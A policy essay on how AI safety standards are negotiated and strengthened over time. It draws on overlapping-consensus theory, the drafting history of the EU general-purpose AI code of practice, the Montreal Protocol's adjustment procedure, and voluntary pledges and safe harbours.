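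The same can happen with an AI standard. Suppose a committee proposes that developers report serious accidents within 72 hours. An insurer supports the rule because it needs data to set prices, a ministry because it wants early warning of cyberattacks, and a consumer group because the reports would help injured people sue. None of them has to persuade the others, and the rule is the same whichever reason is best.

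The political philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies can accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons that come from their own beliefs. A devout person might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because nobody should have to profess a faith. Rawls was describing agreement on general principles, which he expected to last because everyone would regard them as right, whereas Sunstein was describing agreement on particular decisions that leaves the general principles open. Sunstein's version is usually the closer fit for a standards committee, which has to agree on particular clauses.

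In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. Some researchers concentrated on present problems such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others on the possible dangers of much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas argue that the two camps should set their disagreement aside when they are unlikely to resolve it soon and they share an urgent practical problem.

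They suggest several policies that both camps could support. One is a norm that researchers consider how their work could be misused before publishing it. The first camp might support it to limit fraud and misinformation, and the second to prevent the open release of dangerous systems later on. Another is regulation of AI that manipulates what people see and believe. Such manipulation threatens citizens' independence now and might one day let a generation make its values permanent.

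Each of these policies addresses the risks both camps care about, even though the text leaves out their reasons. Dropping discrimination from a testing standard is different because it leaves out a risk one camp cares about, as well as that camp's reasons. Sunstein's idea therefore supports choosing measures that work against many harms at once much more than it supports shortening the list of harms.

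Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break without warning, because nobody has worked out how far the parties agree. For example, two governments might agree that outside experts must test whether models can help with biological weapons, one because it fears terrorists and the other mainly because it wants to slow down foreign companies. Once a model passes the test easily, the first government will want it released and the second will want more tests.

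Stix and Maas also call such agreements stopgaps. Parties that agree too early on one policy may never have the conversation that would have led them all to prefer a better one. A careless agreement may also rest on a vague value, such as responsible development, instead of specifying a certification scheme with particular tests. They call this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, because the parties stop debating their principles without gaining a concrete policy. The "prudence" clause in the Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic and Nvidia could both accept, has this fault.

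### Whether a disputed topic sinks the rest

Whether a disputed topic will prevent agreement on a standard depends on how much the objecting party would lose. Suppose a consumer group, a government and a developer would each gain 5 units from a standard on biological weapons, compared with having no standard. The consumer group proposes adding rules on discrimination, which would give it another 6 units, make no difference to the government, and leave the developer 3 units worse off. The developer would still gain 2 units from the combined standard, so it will accept if its only alternative is no standard.

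If the developer would lose 7 from the rules on discrimination, it would end up 2 worse off overall and refuse the whole text. A disputed topic leads an objector to refuse the whole text only when its loss from that topic is greater than its gain from everything else. As in the veto model, though, the developer may exaggerate its loss. If it claims a loss of 7 when the real one is 3, and the committee drops the topic, the developer gains 5 instead of 2. A committee that drops every disputed topic will therefore often give up more than it had to.

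People disagree about whether crowded agendas cause talks to fail. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, thinks they contribute. He writes that the international AI summits covered more subjects from one meeting to the next, and that without a clear agenda participants confuse different kinds of risk, talk past each other and engage only superficially. His account is plausible, but he does not compare the summits with talks that stayed focused.

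Hung also proposes adding specialised groups alongside the broad forums, a milder remedy than dropping topics. Each group would include governments, companies, academics and civil society, and would report its conclusions to the larger meeting. His example subjects are the fairness of algorithms and the privacy of training data, which would be among the first topics left out of a list of extreme risks. He also warns that treating AI as a threat in itself, like nuclear weapons, pushes other safety problems aside and sets safety advocates against industry.

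Including disputed topics can even help progress on the others. Stix and Maas observe that scandals over discrimination, secrecy and surveillance have driven much of AI policy, and cite the campaign against a discriminatory algorithm that Britain used in visa decisions. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and policymakers may respond only after they see concrete harm, so they recommend reporting accidents to build support for a treaty on advanced AI. If that is right, an agenda limited to catastrophes that have not happened loses some of the public pressure it needs.

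### Who loses when a topic goes

Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, made the case for breadth before the first AI Safety Summit. They work at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of data and AI on society. They divide the harms from AI into four kinds:

- accidents, such as a car crash or an unfair rejection by software that sorts job applications
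- misuse, such as deliberate misinformation
- harms in the supply chain, including poor working conditions, pollution and the misuse of personal data
- structural harms, such as the concentration of economic power in a few companies

They argue that all four belong under "AI safety" because people use the word "safety" broadly in other fields. They say a definition based on extreme risks would leave every system then in use outside international rules, although some were already doing harm. They also doubt that a system's danger rises with its technical power, since an ordinary system can cause unexpected damage if somebody uses it in a new setting without testing it there.

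Their most important question is "safety for whom, and from what?" Fake pornography harms mostly women, while bad labour practices in the AI supply chain harm mostly low-paid workers in poorer countries. People who face none of these harms may sincerely rank them low. The consensus procedures described earlier make this worse, because a topic counts as disputed only if somebody whose agreement matters disputes it. A developer may get a clause on discrimination removed by objecting to it, while an advocacy group that opposes the removal usually has no vote and the people who suffer the discrimination rarely take part.

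Davies and Birtwistle argue that standards can cover a broad range of risks without neglecting extreme ones. They say testing before release, clear responsibility for harm and public involvement would help with many dangers at once. This is the strongest part of their case, and it matches what Stix and Maas found when they looked for shared policies. Davies and Birtwistle's 2023 description of extreme risks as speculative is less convincing now, but the case for protecting people from present harms does not depend on it.

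They say less about the drawbacks of breadth. A laboratory can test the same model for bias and for weapons risks, but it needs different experts for each, and a committee has to negotiate each clause. Governments can also cover every subject by committing to almost nothing, as they did in the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025.

Hung's tracks would avoid some of this, but they could move at different speeds, and companies could send their best people to the ones they like. Among the groups writing European standards for the AI Act, the one on quality management finished well before the one on bias. If the authorities make each standard binding as soon as it is finished, the people who depend on the slowest track will wait longest for protection.

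### How the EU code changed between drafts

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a useful test because its drafters published successive versions. The European Commission's AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They wrote the text after consulting hundreds of participants from industry, universities and civil society. No participant could veto a draft, but any company could refuse to sign the final code. The safety parts apply only to providers of models with systemic risk, a group the drafters expected to be small.

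The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) committed signatories to "treat the following as systemic risks": cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and "Large-scale illegal discrimination". Signatories had to work out how each risk they identified could arise and sort the risks into levels of severity, with at least one level that would be intolerable without safeguards.

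The drafters had not decided how to handle sexual images of children or intimate images made without consent, and asked how the taxonomy, or list of risks, should address them. Signatories committed to set up whistleblower reporting channels, provide "appropriate whistleblowing protections", and tell their staff about an AI Office mailbox for complaints once it existed.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in December. It still contained commitments on the taxonomy of risks and on protecting whistleblowers. The chairs warned readers not to treat anything as settled, because the chairs might not yet have reconsidered the passages they left unchanged.

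The large change came in March 2025 with the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which committed signatories to "selecting and further characterising" the systemic risks significant enough to need attention. Some risks remained compulsory, but the draft moved discrimination, threats to privacy and other fundamental rights, sexual images of children, and intimate images made without consent to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". It also dropped the planned performance indicators for showing whether a company had met each measure, and sharpened the reporting duties instead.

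The Commission published the final code in July 2025. It names four risks that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess: the weapons risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and must consider risks to fundamental rights when they do.

| Version | Disputed risks | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Discrimination is on the compulsory list; sexual images of children are an open question | Reporting channels and "appropriate" protections |
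| Second, December 2024 | A commitment on the list of risks remains; critics date the downgrading to the next draft | A separate commitment on protections remains |
| Third, March 2025 | All of them are optional | A promise not to retaliate against workers who take information about systemic risks to the authorities |
| Final, July 2025 | None is on the compulsory list, but signatories must consider them when looking for further risks | Protection from retaliation is one example of a healthy attitude to risk |

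The final version gave the critics part of what they wanted. A company must now consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind and do nothing more about it. The first draft had left open whether companies must consider sexual images of children. The third draft's answer was disappointing, and critics called it a downgrade, but it did not remove a requirement that the first draft had contained.

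Whistleblowers probably lost less than the table suggests, because the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, as the first draft pointed out. The code could have added the most protection for workers who see a danger that does not clearly break any rule.

Some requirements became stricter while the list of risks became shorter. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital-rights group CDT welcomed a stronger duty to obtain outside assessments, starting before a model's release, and a new requirement that companies identify the process they would use to decide not to release a model. Supporters of narrow coverage hope for this exchange of fewer risks for firmer duties on those that remain. But the assessors had to examine only the risks that the company had identified. CDT also objected that the third draft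 reversed the default on publication. Companies had been encouraged to publish their safety documents with sensitive passages removed, and now had to publish only where this was necessary for dealing with systemic risk.

### The drafters' reasons and the critics' replies

The drafters accepted that the optional risks were serious, but CDT quotes them as saying that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including those on data protection and online platforms. A related argument was that harms to fundamental rights arise mostly when a company builds a product on top of a model, so that company, known as the downstream provider, should be responsible for them.

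This argument has some merit. The same model can translate menus and rank job applicants, and only the second use is likely to keep someone from getting a job. The company that builds the recruitment tool knows who will use it and for what purpose.

CDT replied that the other laws leave gaps. A product built on a risky model may fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, and the Act's risk management duties then do not apply to it. If the product is high-risk, its provider is only required to address risks that can reasonably be reduced through the product's design or by informing users, and the provider usually cannot change the underlying model. The code also gave downstream providers little information about the model's training data. The Digital Services Act's duty to assess risks applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

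The Ada Lovelace Institute compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of relying only on inspections of each vehicle. The comparison fits some harms better than others. Whether a model discriminates depends a good deal on how it is used, but a sexual image of a child is illegal whatever product it comes from, and the model's developer chose the training data. The argument for regulating harms downstream is therefore weakest for this material, which most people would have expected every party to condemn.

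*Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter from advocacy groups and researchers (5Rights Foundation, Ada Lovelace Institute and others, 2025), criticized the change for a different reason. The drafters had said they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The letter replied that only one of the industry frameworks they cited included a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse. The code would therefore have been strict, as defined here, on the disputed risks, because most companies would have had to do something new to follow it.

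The Ada Lovelace Institute signed that letter. In its separate response to the third draft, it said that the safeguards had been "considerably diluted" since the first draft and that whistleblower protections had "seemingly" been cut back. It expected the code to serve, for now, more as a compliance tool than as a way to raise standards. It still urged EU institutions to go ahead with the code and strengthen it later. Like the party that wants a strictness of 8 in the veto model, the institute preferred a weak text to none.

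### Whether narrowing won signatures

The letter expressed concern that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". If maximum sign-up was the aim, the effort largely succeeded. By August 2025 some two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer had.

The number of signatories overstates the safety chapter's reach. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the drafters expected the rules on systemic risk to affect only 5 to 15 companies at any time. Several signatories are small firms that build no models covered by those rules, so the safety chapter placed no obligations on them. Its reach depends on the few companies that build the largest models, and most of the American and European ones signed.

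Meta did not sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the code, especially on copyright, would harm innovation. So xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

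Meta stayed out even after the drafters had shortened the list of risks, so the concession did not win over the most prominent objector. xAI accepted the chapter from which the drafters had removed the risk of discrimination, and rejected the chapters where they had made no such change. Narrowing the chapter may have persuaded xAI, but the company may never have minded it much, as it had already published its own draft risk framework in February 2025.

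The companies also had a reason to sign that did not depend on the list of risks. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply whether or not a company signs, so a company that refused would still have had to satisfy the Act without the code. That may have made a longer list tolerable. Nobody can know how many companies would have signed a code that still listed discrimination as a risk.

The drafters may have been following the Act's wording rather than bargaining. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, this excludes harms that weaker models cause just as well, however serious. The code would then cover help with building a weapon but might not cover ordinary discrimination.

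CDT and the joint letter reject this reading. The Act's definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and its preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. Representatives of the Parliament and Council who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission in March 2025 to object. CDT adds that discrimination can grow with capability. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that finding holds generally, some discrimination would qualify as a systemic risk even on the strict reading.

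The timing does not show which explanation is right. The Act's wording was the same in November 2024, when the drafters put discrimination on the compulsory list, so the wording alone cannot explain why they took it off four months later. But the drafters also used the first draft to ask participants what criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic, which shows that they had not yet chosen a reading of the Act. They may have settled on the strict reading after legal advice from the AI Office. Or they may have found two readings defensible and chosen the one that would get more companies to sign the code, in which case both explanations are partly true.

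Some documents could show which explanation is more likely. The drafters received 354 responses to a survey on the first draft and 336 on the second, and held separate workshops with model providers. Bargaining becomes more likely if companies named discrimination or child sexual abuse material as a reason not to sign and the legal advice came afterwards. The legal explanation becomes more likely if the AI Office gave its advice first, or if companies complained only about copyright and outside testing.

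The Commission's treatment of companies that did not sign the code would be another test. Meta, which did not sign, must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act, and the Commission can be strict with it without losing a signatory. If officials ask Meta only about the four named risks, they probably believe the narrow reading. If they also ask about discrimination, the code's shorter list looks more like a concession made to reach agreement.

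## Starting narrow and tightening later

The Ada Lovelace Institute thought the EU code of practice was too weak, but it still urged the EU to adopt the code and strengthen it later. People who defend modest standards often reason this way. They admit that the first text will change little, but they expect it to bring the parties together, get them used to testing and reporting, and give them something to improve.

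The argument depends on three predictions that its supporters do not always state:

- the parties will reopen the text
- they will then make it stricter, not looser
- in the meantime, the modest text will not keep out a stronger rule that somebody would otherwise have adopted

If the parties never reopen the standard, it stays as weak as it began, which may still be better than nothing. But if it prevents a stronger rule, people end up less safe than they would have been with no standard.

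### Who joins first

The founders of a standard can recruit many members with a weak text and tighten it later, or start with a few members and a strict text and admit others later. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom pointed out that many international organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually want, and argued that this can be a rational choice.

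The veto model shows one such reason. Its four parties want a testing standard set at strictness 1, 3, 5 and 8 respectively, where 0 means no standard. Suppose every change needs every member's agreement. If all four start together, the strictest text they can agree on is 2. Three of them would later like to raise it, but the party that wants 1 would be worse off with any increase, so it refuses and the text stays at 2.

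Now suppose the parties wanting 5 and 8 start alone and settle on 5. The party that wants 3 prefers 5 to nothing, so it joins if membership is the only way to get the standard's benefits. It then wants to lower the strictness to 3, but the founders refuse. The standard ends up with three members and a strictness of 5. Under a consensus rule, the first text is hard to change, which helps the strict parties only if they write that text.

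Majority voting helps a wide coalition less than one might expect. If any three members can revise the text, they can raise it from 2 to 4 but no further, because the party that wants 3 would find anything above 4 worse than the current 2. Starting from no standard, the same three parties could have agreed on anything up to 6. The party in the middle is now fairly satisfied with the modest text, so it will no longer accept a strict one. A modest first standard can therefore prevent a stronger one even if nobody intends it to.

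One drawback of starting small is that the party that wants 1 never joins. If that party builds the most dangerous systems, the strict standard will do little against misuse. The party that wants 3 may also stay out if it can benefit from the others' restraint without joining. The founders therefore need to offer something that only members can have. The EU can insist that new member states accept its existing laws because membership brings access to its single market. In Dario Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, advanced chips would be the members-only benefit.

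Starting with everyone can still work if the parties' wishes change. If testing became so cheap that the most reluctant party wanted 4 instead of 1, all four could agree to raise the standard from 2 to 4. Otherwise the parties need a revision rule that binds those who vote against a change. The Montreal Protocol had such a rule, and its parties' wishes also changed.

### How the Montreal Protocol tightened

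The Montreal Protocol began as a modest agreement and became a strict one. In 1985, 20 countries signed the Vienna Convention, which supported research and the exchange of information on the ozone layer but left any controls to later agreements. The protocol followed in 1987 and required developed countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, from the 1986 level by 1998, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. It also required a freeze on the production of halons, used in fire-fighting equipment.

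*Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, an explainer from the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, compares projections of how much ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine would have reached the stratosphere under successive versions of the treaty.

| Version | Rule on CFCs for developed countries | Projected chlorine and bromine |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | A 50% cut by 1998 | Keeps rising, but more slowly |
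| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | Keeps rising, but more slowly |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Falls in the long term |

Neither the 1987 text of the Montreal Protocol nor the 1990 version would have solved the problem of ozone depletion, even if every country had obeyed it. Human emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2014, and the stratosphere should return to its 1980 condition around the middle of this century.

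The treaty may not have caused all of this success. Economists cited by Downs and colleagues thought that the first cuts only required what polluters were already willing to do. NOAA's projection for a world without the treaty, in which chlorine and bromine rise nearly tenfold by the 2050s, assumes that emissions would have grown by about 3% a year. If companies would have changed chemicals anyway, the treaty achieved less than the projection suggests. But it is harder to believe that they would have stopped almost completely by 1996 without the treaty.

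The treaty's unusual feature is its procedure for tightening the limits on chemicals that it already covers, known as adjustment. Under the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which the parties have amended several times, the steps are as follows:

1. The parties assess how the existing controls are working.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
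3. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. An adjustment needs two-thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
5. The decision binds every party, and normally takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary notifies them.

According to the EPA, the US environmental regulator, adjustments to the Montreal Protocol apply automatically to all countries that ratified it, so no parliament has to approve them. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties used both methods in London in 1990. The adjustments took effect in 1991 and the amendment in 1992, according to a timeline from UNEP, the UN's environment programme.

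A member government therefore accepts that it may be bound by future limits it votes against. The double majority now gives it some protection, since neither rich nor poor countries can outvote the other group as a whole. It can also withdraw, but it will then face the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members.

This is a much stronger revision rule than most standards bodies have. Even CEN, whose members must adopt standards they voted against, binds only national standards bodies, and companies can choose not to follow its standards.

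The parties also used the treaty to address problems with the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Many manufacturers switched to related chemicals called HCFCs, which do 88 to 98% less damage to the ozone layer than one of the most common CFCs. In 2007 the parties moved the deadline for ending HCFCs ten years earlier, to 2030. HFCs, another replacement, don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so the parties added them to the treaty by amendment in 2016.

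### What AI would need to copy

NOAA attributes the strengthening of the Montreal Protocol after 1987 to more certain science and the availability of substitutes. A company that made refrigerators could change the chemical and go on selling refrigerators. AI developers often can't make a similar switch, because a model's ability to find security holes is useful both to people defending a network and to people attacking it. Removing that ability also removes something customers pay for. Some safeguards, such as better protection against model theft, do let a developer sell the same product as before. Drafters should find these requirements the easiest to tighten.

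Trade restrictions mattered too. The treaty limited trade in CFCs with countries outside it so that producers could not move there, as Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. Trade in AI models is harder to restrict because anyone can send a copy over the internet without passing through customs. Controls on advanced chips are the closest equivalent, because chips are physical objects that a few companies make. These controls can slow down a country that wants to train large models, but not a criminal who downloads an existing one.

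The parties to the protocol also agreed on what to measure. A country's consumption of a chemical is its production plus its imports minus its exports, and the treaty sets each limit as a percentage of the level in a base year. To tighten a limit from 50% to zero, governments only have to change a number and a date. An AI standard that requires "adequate testing" has no number to change, so governments would have to renegotiate the wording to make it stricter. They can count the computing power used to train a model, but that measures the model's size rather than the harm it can do.

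The help for poorer countries would be the easiest part to copy. They had more time to phase out the chemicals, and the Multilateral Fund helped them pay for new technology. Bernauer and colleagues' finding that assistance attracts members suggests that similar help would bring more countries into an AI standard. It would make less difference for the most advanced models, because their developers are mostly rich.

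An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol normally takes at least a year, because it must be proposed six months before the meeting that decides on it and takes legal effect six months after the decision. Developed countries took nine years, from 1987 to 1996, to phase out CFCs. Defenders of a modest AI standard must assume that nothing irreversible will happen during a similar wait, or that revision will be much faster.

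### The case that security agreements begin narrow

*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) generalises from cases like this. It argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology, and instead start with "narrow, practical risk reduction" and build on it, as they did with civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease monitoring. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished the article from Forbes, and its views are the author's own.

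The article finds the beginnings of such an agreement in the laws and guidance of rival powers. Policymakers in very different political systems worry about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and systems that operators cannot control. Many also favour testing the most powerful models before release and reporting serious incidents quickly. In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme giving the government up to 30 days' access to such models before release. The order rejected compulsory licensing. In China, Shanghai AI Lab also requires tests for extreme risks before release, under a framework it wrote with Concordia.

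One weakness of the historical argument is that its examples, aviation, nuclear safety and disease monitoring, are all regimes that grew. To know how often narrow agreements grow, one would also have to count those that stayed small or disappeared. The Mediterranean Plan began with weak limits on dumping, and pollution then increased.

The article also proposes that the threshold for giving AI systems extra scrutiny should remain "tightly scoped" to the four risks and not become a licence for sweeping global regulation. The agreement might therefore become stricter on those risks, but people worried about discrimination or jobs could not expect it to cover their concerns later.

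Drafters who defend a modest text as a first step can win over advocacy groups by promising that it will grow, but a government that fears regulation may then refuse to sign. If they promise the government that the text won't grow, the advocacy groups lose their reason to accept it. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by stating in its preamble that its ultimate objective was to eliminate ozone-depleting substances, and governments joined knowing that.

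Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, also favours a narrow start, but for a more limited reason. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, he argues that international cooperation realistically needs American support, which is easier to get if the focus stays on the most advanced models. He hopes that leading states will first share methods for making models secure, which might become a starting point for global standards. He does not expect security talks to expand to diversity and social harms, which he thinks belong in separate processes because combining them would weaken the results on both.

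### What happened to the pledges made since 2023

AI pledges have sometimes become law. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and keep to them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework of this kind and follow it. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and signatories of its code of practice do so through a written framework.

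The European Parliament approved the AI Act two months before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul pledge cannot explain the Act's duties. The pledge may have influenced the code of practice, whose drafters wanted to build on frameworks that companies already had.

The laws also made the pledge more binding without making it much stricter. A Californian developer has to follow its framework, but it still decides which risks are intolerable. According to GCSP, the state did add a requirement that companies report critical safety incidents, including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). New York's RAISE Act requires notification within about 72 hours.

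Other commitments have become weaker. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On a plain reading, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not mitigate.

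The company's reasoning has some force, because if it stops while a less careful rival continues, the rival may reach the dangerous capability first. Amodei has also continued to call for developers to slow down together. But the case shows that a law does little to protect a pledge the company can rewrite. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow its published framework, but a company that wants to do less can publish a weaker one.

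Governments have retreated too. Kraus (2025) notes in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 Statement on AI for Prosperity. In 2023, the G7 had agreed on a code of conduct that advised developers to test for biological threats and invest in cybersecurity. That code drew heavily on the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House that year, according to a former White House adviser whom Kraus quotes.

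Counting words is a crude way to measure policy, and the 2025 statement did not cancel the code. But Kraus also points out that Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. The British institute also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, although it had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.

Kraus's account gives some support to starting with a narrow text. The Trump administration associated AI safety with left-wing social policy, and its AI Action Plan criticised "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas". The G7 code covered misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as biological threats. A code without those topics might have been harder to dismiss. But Kraus also lists the administration's dislike of foreign regulation, its competition with China and pressure from industry, and a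 narrower code would not have changed these.

The direction changed again in November 2026 with the Paris call. France, which had focused the February 2025 summit mainly on investment, now asked developers to prepare for loss of control. AI commitments since 2023 seem to have followed the politics of the moment. Nothing in their texts required revisions to be stricter than the originals.

### What should happen on a review date

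Drafters often respond to this problem by setting a review date. Its effect depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree at the review.

A party that wants weaker rules may only have to wait, because an agreement can expire or stay unchanged. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies signed an accord to reduce the risks that AI posed to elections. It expired at the end of that year, and Kraus reports that the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. More often the text stays the same, since the members of a standards body such as CEN can complete a periodic review without changing anything.

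The Montreal Protocol has a third arrangement, in which the limits tighten unless the parties decide otherwise, so a government that wants more time has to persuade the others. Its current text freezes consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cuts it to 25% of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996, except for uses that the parties agree are essential.

An AI committee could do the same by requiring, say, 10 days of outside testing at first and 30 days three years later. Reluctant members would know about the 30-day requirement from the start, so they might reject the whole text. They are more likely to accept it if they expect testing to become cheaper. Whoever has the power to change the schedule could also delay it. The EU set dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties and then postponed them, although it had to pass a new regulation to do so.

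### How a floor becomes a ceiling

The Montreal Protocol expressly allows its parties to take stricter measures than it requires, so its requirements are a minimum. An AI standard can also be written as a minimum but become, in practice, the most that anyone is asked to do.

The EU's presumption of conformity can make it harder for a regulator to demand more than a standard requires. Suppose the AI Act requires adequate testing, and a harmonised standard turns this into 10 days of testing. Before the Commission lists the standard, a regulator can argue that a risky product needs 20. Afterwards, the regulator must presume that 10 are enough unless it can prove otherwise, and a company that tests for 20 gets no extra legal benefit. CEN's rule against conflicting national standards has a similar effect.

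Safe harbours work in much the same way outside the EU. They are legal rules that protect anyone who follows a named standard from some penalty or lawsuit. A safe harbour can be stronger than a presumption, because lawmakers may not allow evidence to rebut it. A company that followed the standard would then be protected even if it knew its product was dangerous.

Pre-emption, in which a higher level of government stops lower levels from making their own rules, removes the stricter laws themselves. Kraus reports that in 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing federal laws to replace them. A modest national standard makes pre-emption easier to defend, because supporters can say the subject is already covered.

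Legislators may also decide that they or the companies have done enough. This can happen without any legal rule, and it is the hardest effect to observe because there is no record of laws that were never proposed.

### Whether voluntary rules satisfy the people who want laws

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* with three groups that often demand environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. They first asked participants how much they supported strict measures, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary programme by companies and asked again.

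The programmes differed in strictness and reach. In the demanding ones, companies would make their plastic containers from 70% recycled material, and in the modest ones, from 30%. Either every company in the industry took part or only half did.

Even relatively modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest if the whole industry joined. In simulations summarised by Malhotra (2019), the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68% of cases without a voluntary programme, 16% if every company joined a modest one, and 4% if every company joined a demanding one. Companies could therefore get about four-fifths of the political benefit from the cheaper, modest programme, as long as they all took part. Programmes with only partial membership apparently made little difference.

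These were survey experiments on plastic packaging, so they measure opinions just after people read a description. In a real campaign, opponents would point out how little 30% achieves. The simulations also depend on how the researchers converted opinions into political outcomes. People who drop their demand for a ban may not be mistaken, since a voluntary programme that the whole industry follows may deal with part of the problem at a lower cost. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of activism, corporate self-regulation and the state, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

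A standard that every large developer accepts and that costs them little is the kind most likely to persuade the public that no law is needed. This is awkward for anyone who thinks wide adoption should come first. Malhotra suggests that independent bodies should check what companies do and tell the media, because people otherwise focus more on how many companies have joined than on what they have promised.

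The largest AI developers' earlier voluntary commitments did not stop California and New York from passing laws, which contradicts the strongest version of the claim. The commitments may have made those laws milder, or easier to write by showing legislators what companies could already do. The federal government, by contrast, was still choosing a voluntary scheme in June 2026. Nobody knows what these governments would have done without the commitments, so neither side can cite the laws as proof.

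### Why a safe harbour may still be worth offering

Legal protection for following a standard can lead companies to do no more than it requires, but it is also one of the best ways to get them to adopt it. Nottingham (2024), in *There Are No Standards Police*, discusses this for standards that let internet products work together. These standards are voluntary, and hundreds of them never catch on. If the law treats following a widely reviewed and adopted standard as prima facie evidence of compliance (evidence that stands unless rebutted), a standard that would otherwise have had no chance may get started.

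The case is probably stronger for safety standards than for compatibility standards. A company that adopts a compatibility standard can sell to more customers, while one that adopts a testing standard mostly takes on an extra cost. Legal certainty is one of the few things a regulator can offer in return. Meta complained that the EU code created legal uncertainty, which suggests that companies care about legal certainty, although the code Meta refused to sign was meant to provide it.

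Nottingham's condition is that companies should first have been free to reject the standard, because voluntary adoption tests whether it works. If lawmakers name a standard in advance, businesses will fight harder over its wording and nobody will learn whether it would have succeeded. For safety, however, wide adoption is weaker evidence that a standard works, since companies may adopt it because it requires so little. A regulator who gives legal protection to whichever standard becomes popular could therefore reward the weakest one.

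Regulators can reduce the danger by limiting how long the protection lasts. Suppose a company keeps its safe harbour only while it follows the latest version of the standard. When the committee raises the testing requirement from 10 days to 30, the company has to comply or lose its protection, so wanting legal certainty gives it a reason to follow the stricter text. But companies that know this will resist the revision more strongly inside the committee, and under a consensus rule they may be able to block it. Regulators could discourage this by adding an expiry date. If the safe harbour ended after three years unless a public authority renewed it, a company that blocked every revision would risk losing its protection.

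## Whether companies, regulators or advocacy groups lead

In this section, the leader is whoever writes the first draft of a standard and decides when the text is finished. A regulator that gives companies legal protection for following a standard can also take that protection away. Companies and advocacy groups cannot, and they bring different strengths and weaknesses to a negotiation.

If 30 days of outside testing cost a developer $1 million per model, companies that lead the drafting would have a reason to ask for less testing, because they would pay for it. But they can also put the text into effect by adopting it. A regulator wouldn't pay for the testing, although a government that wants its AI industry to grow may worry about the cost. The regulator's main advantage is that it can change what happens if the parties don't agree. In the veto model, a credible strict law moved the text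 that all four parties would accept from at most 2 to at least 6.

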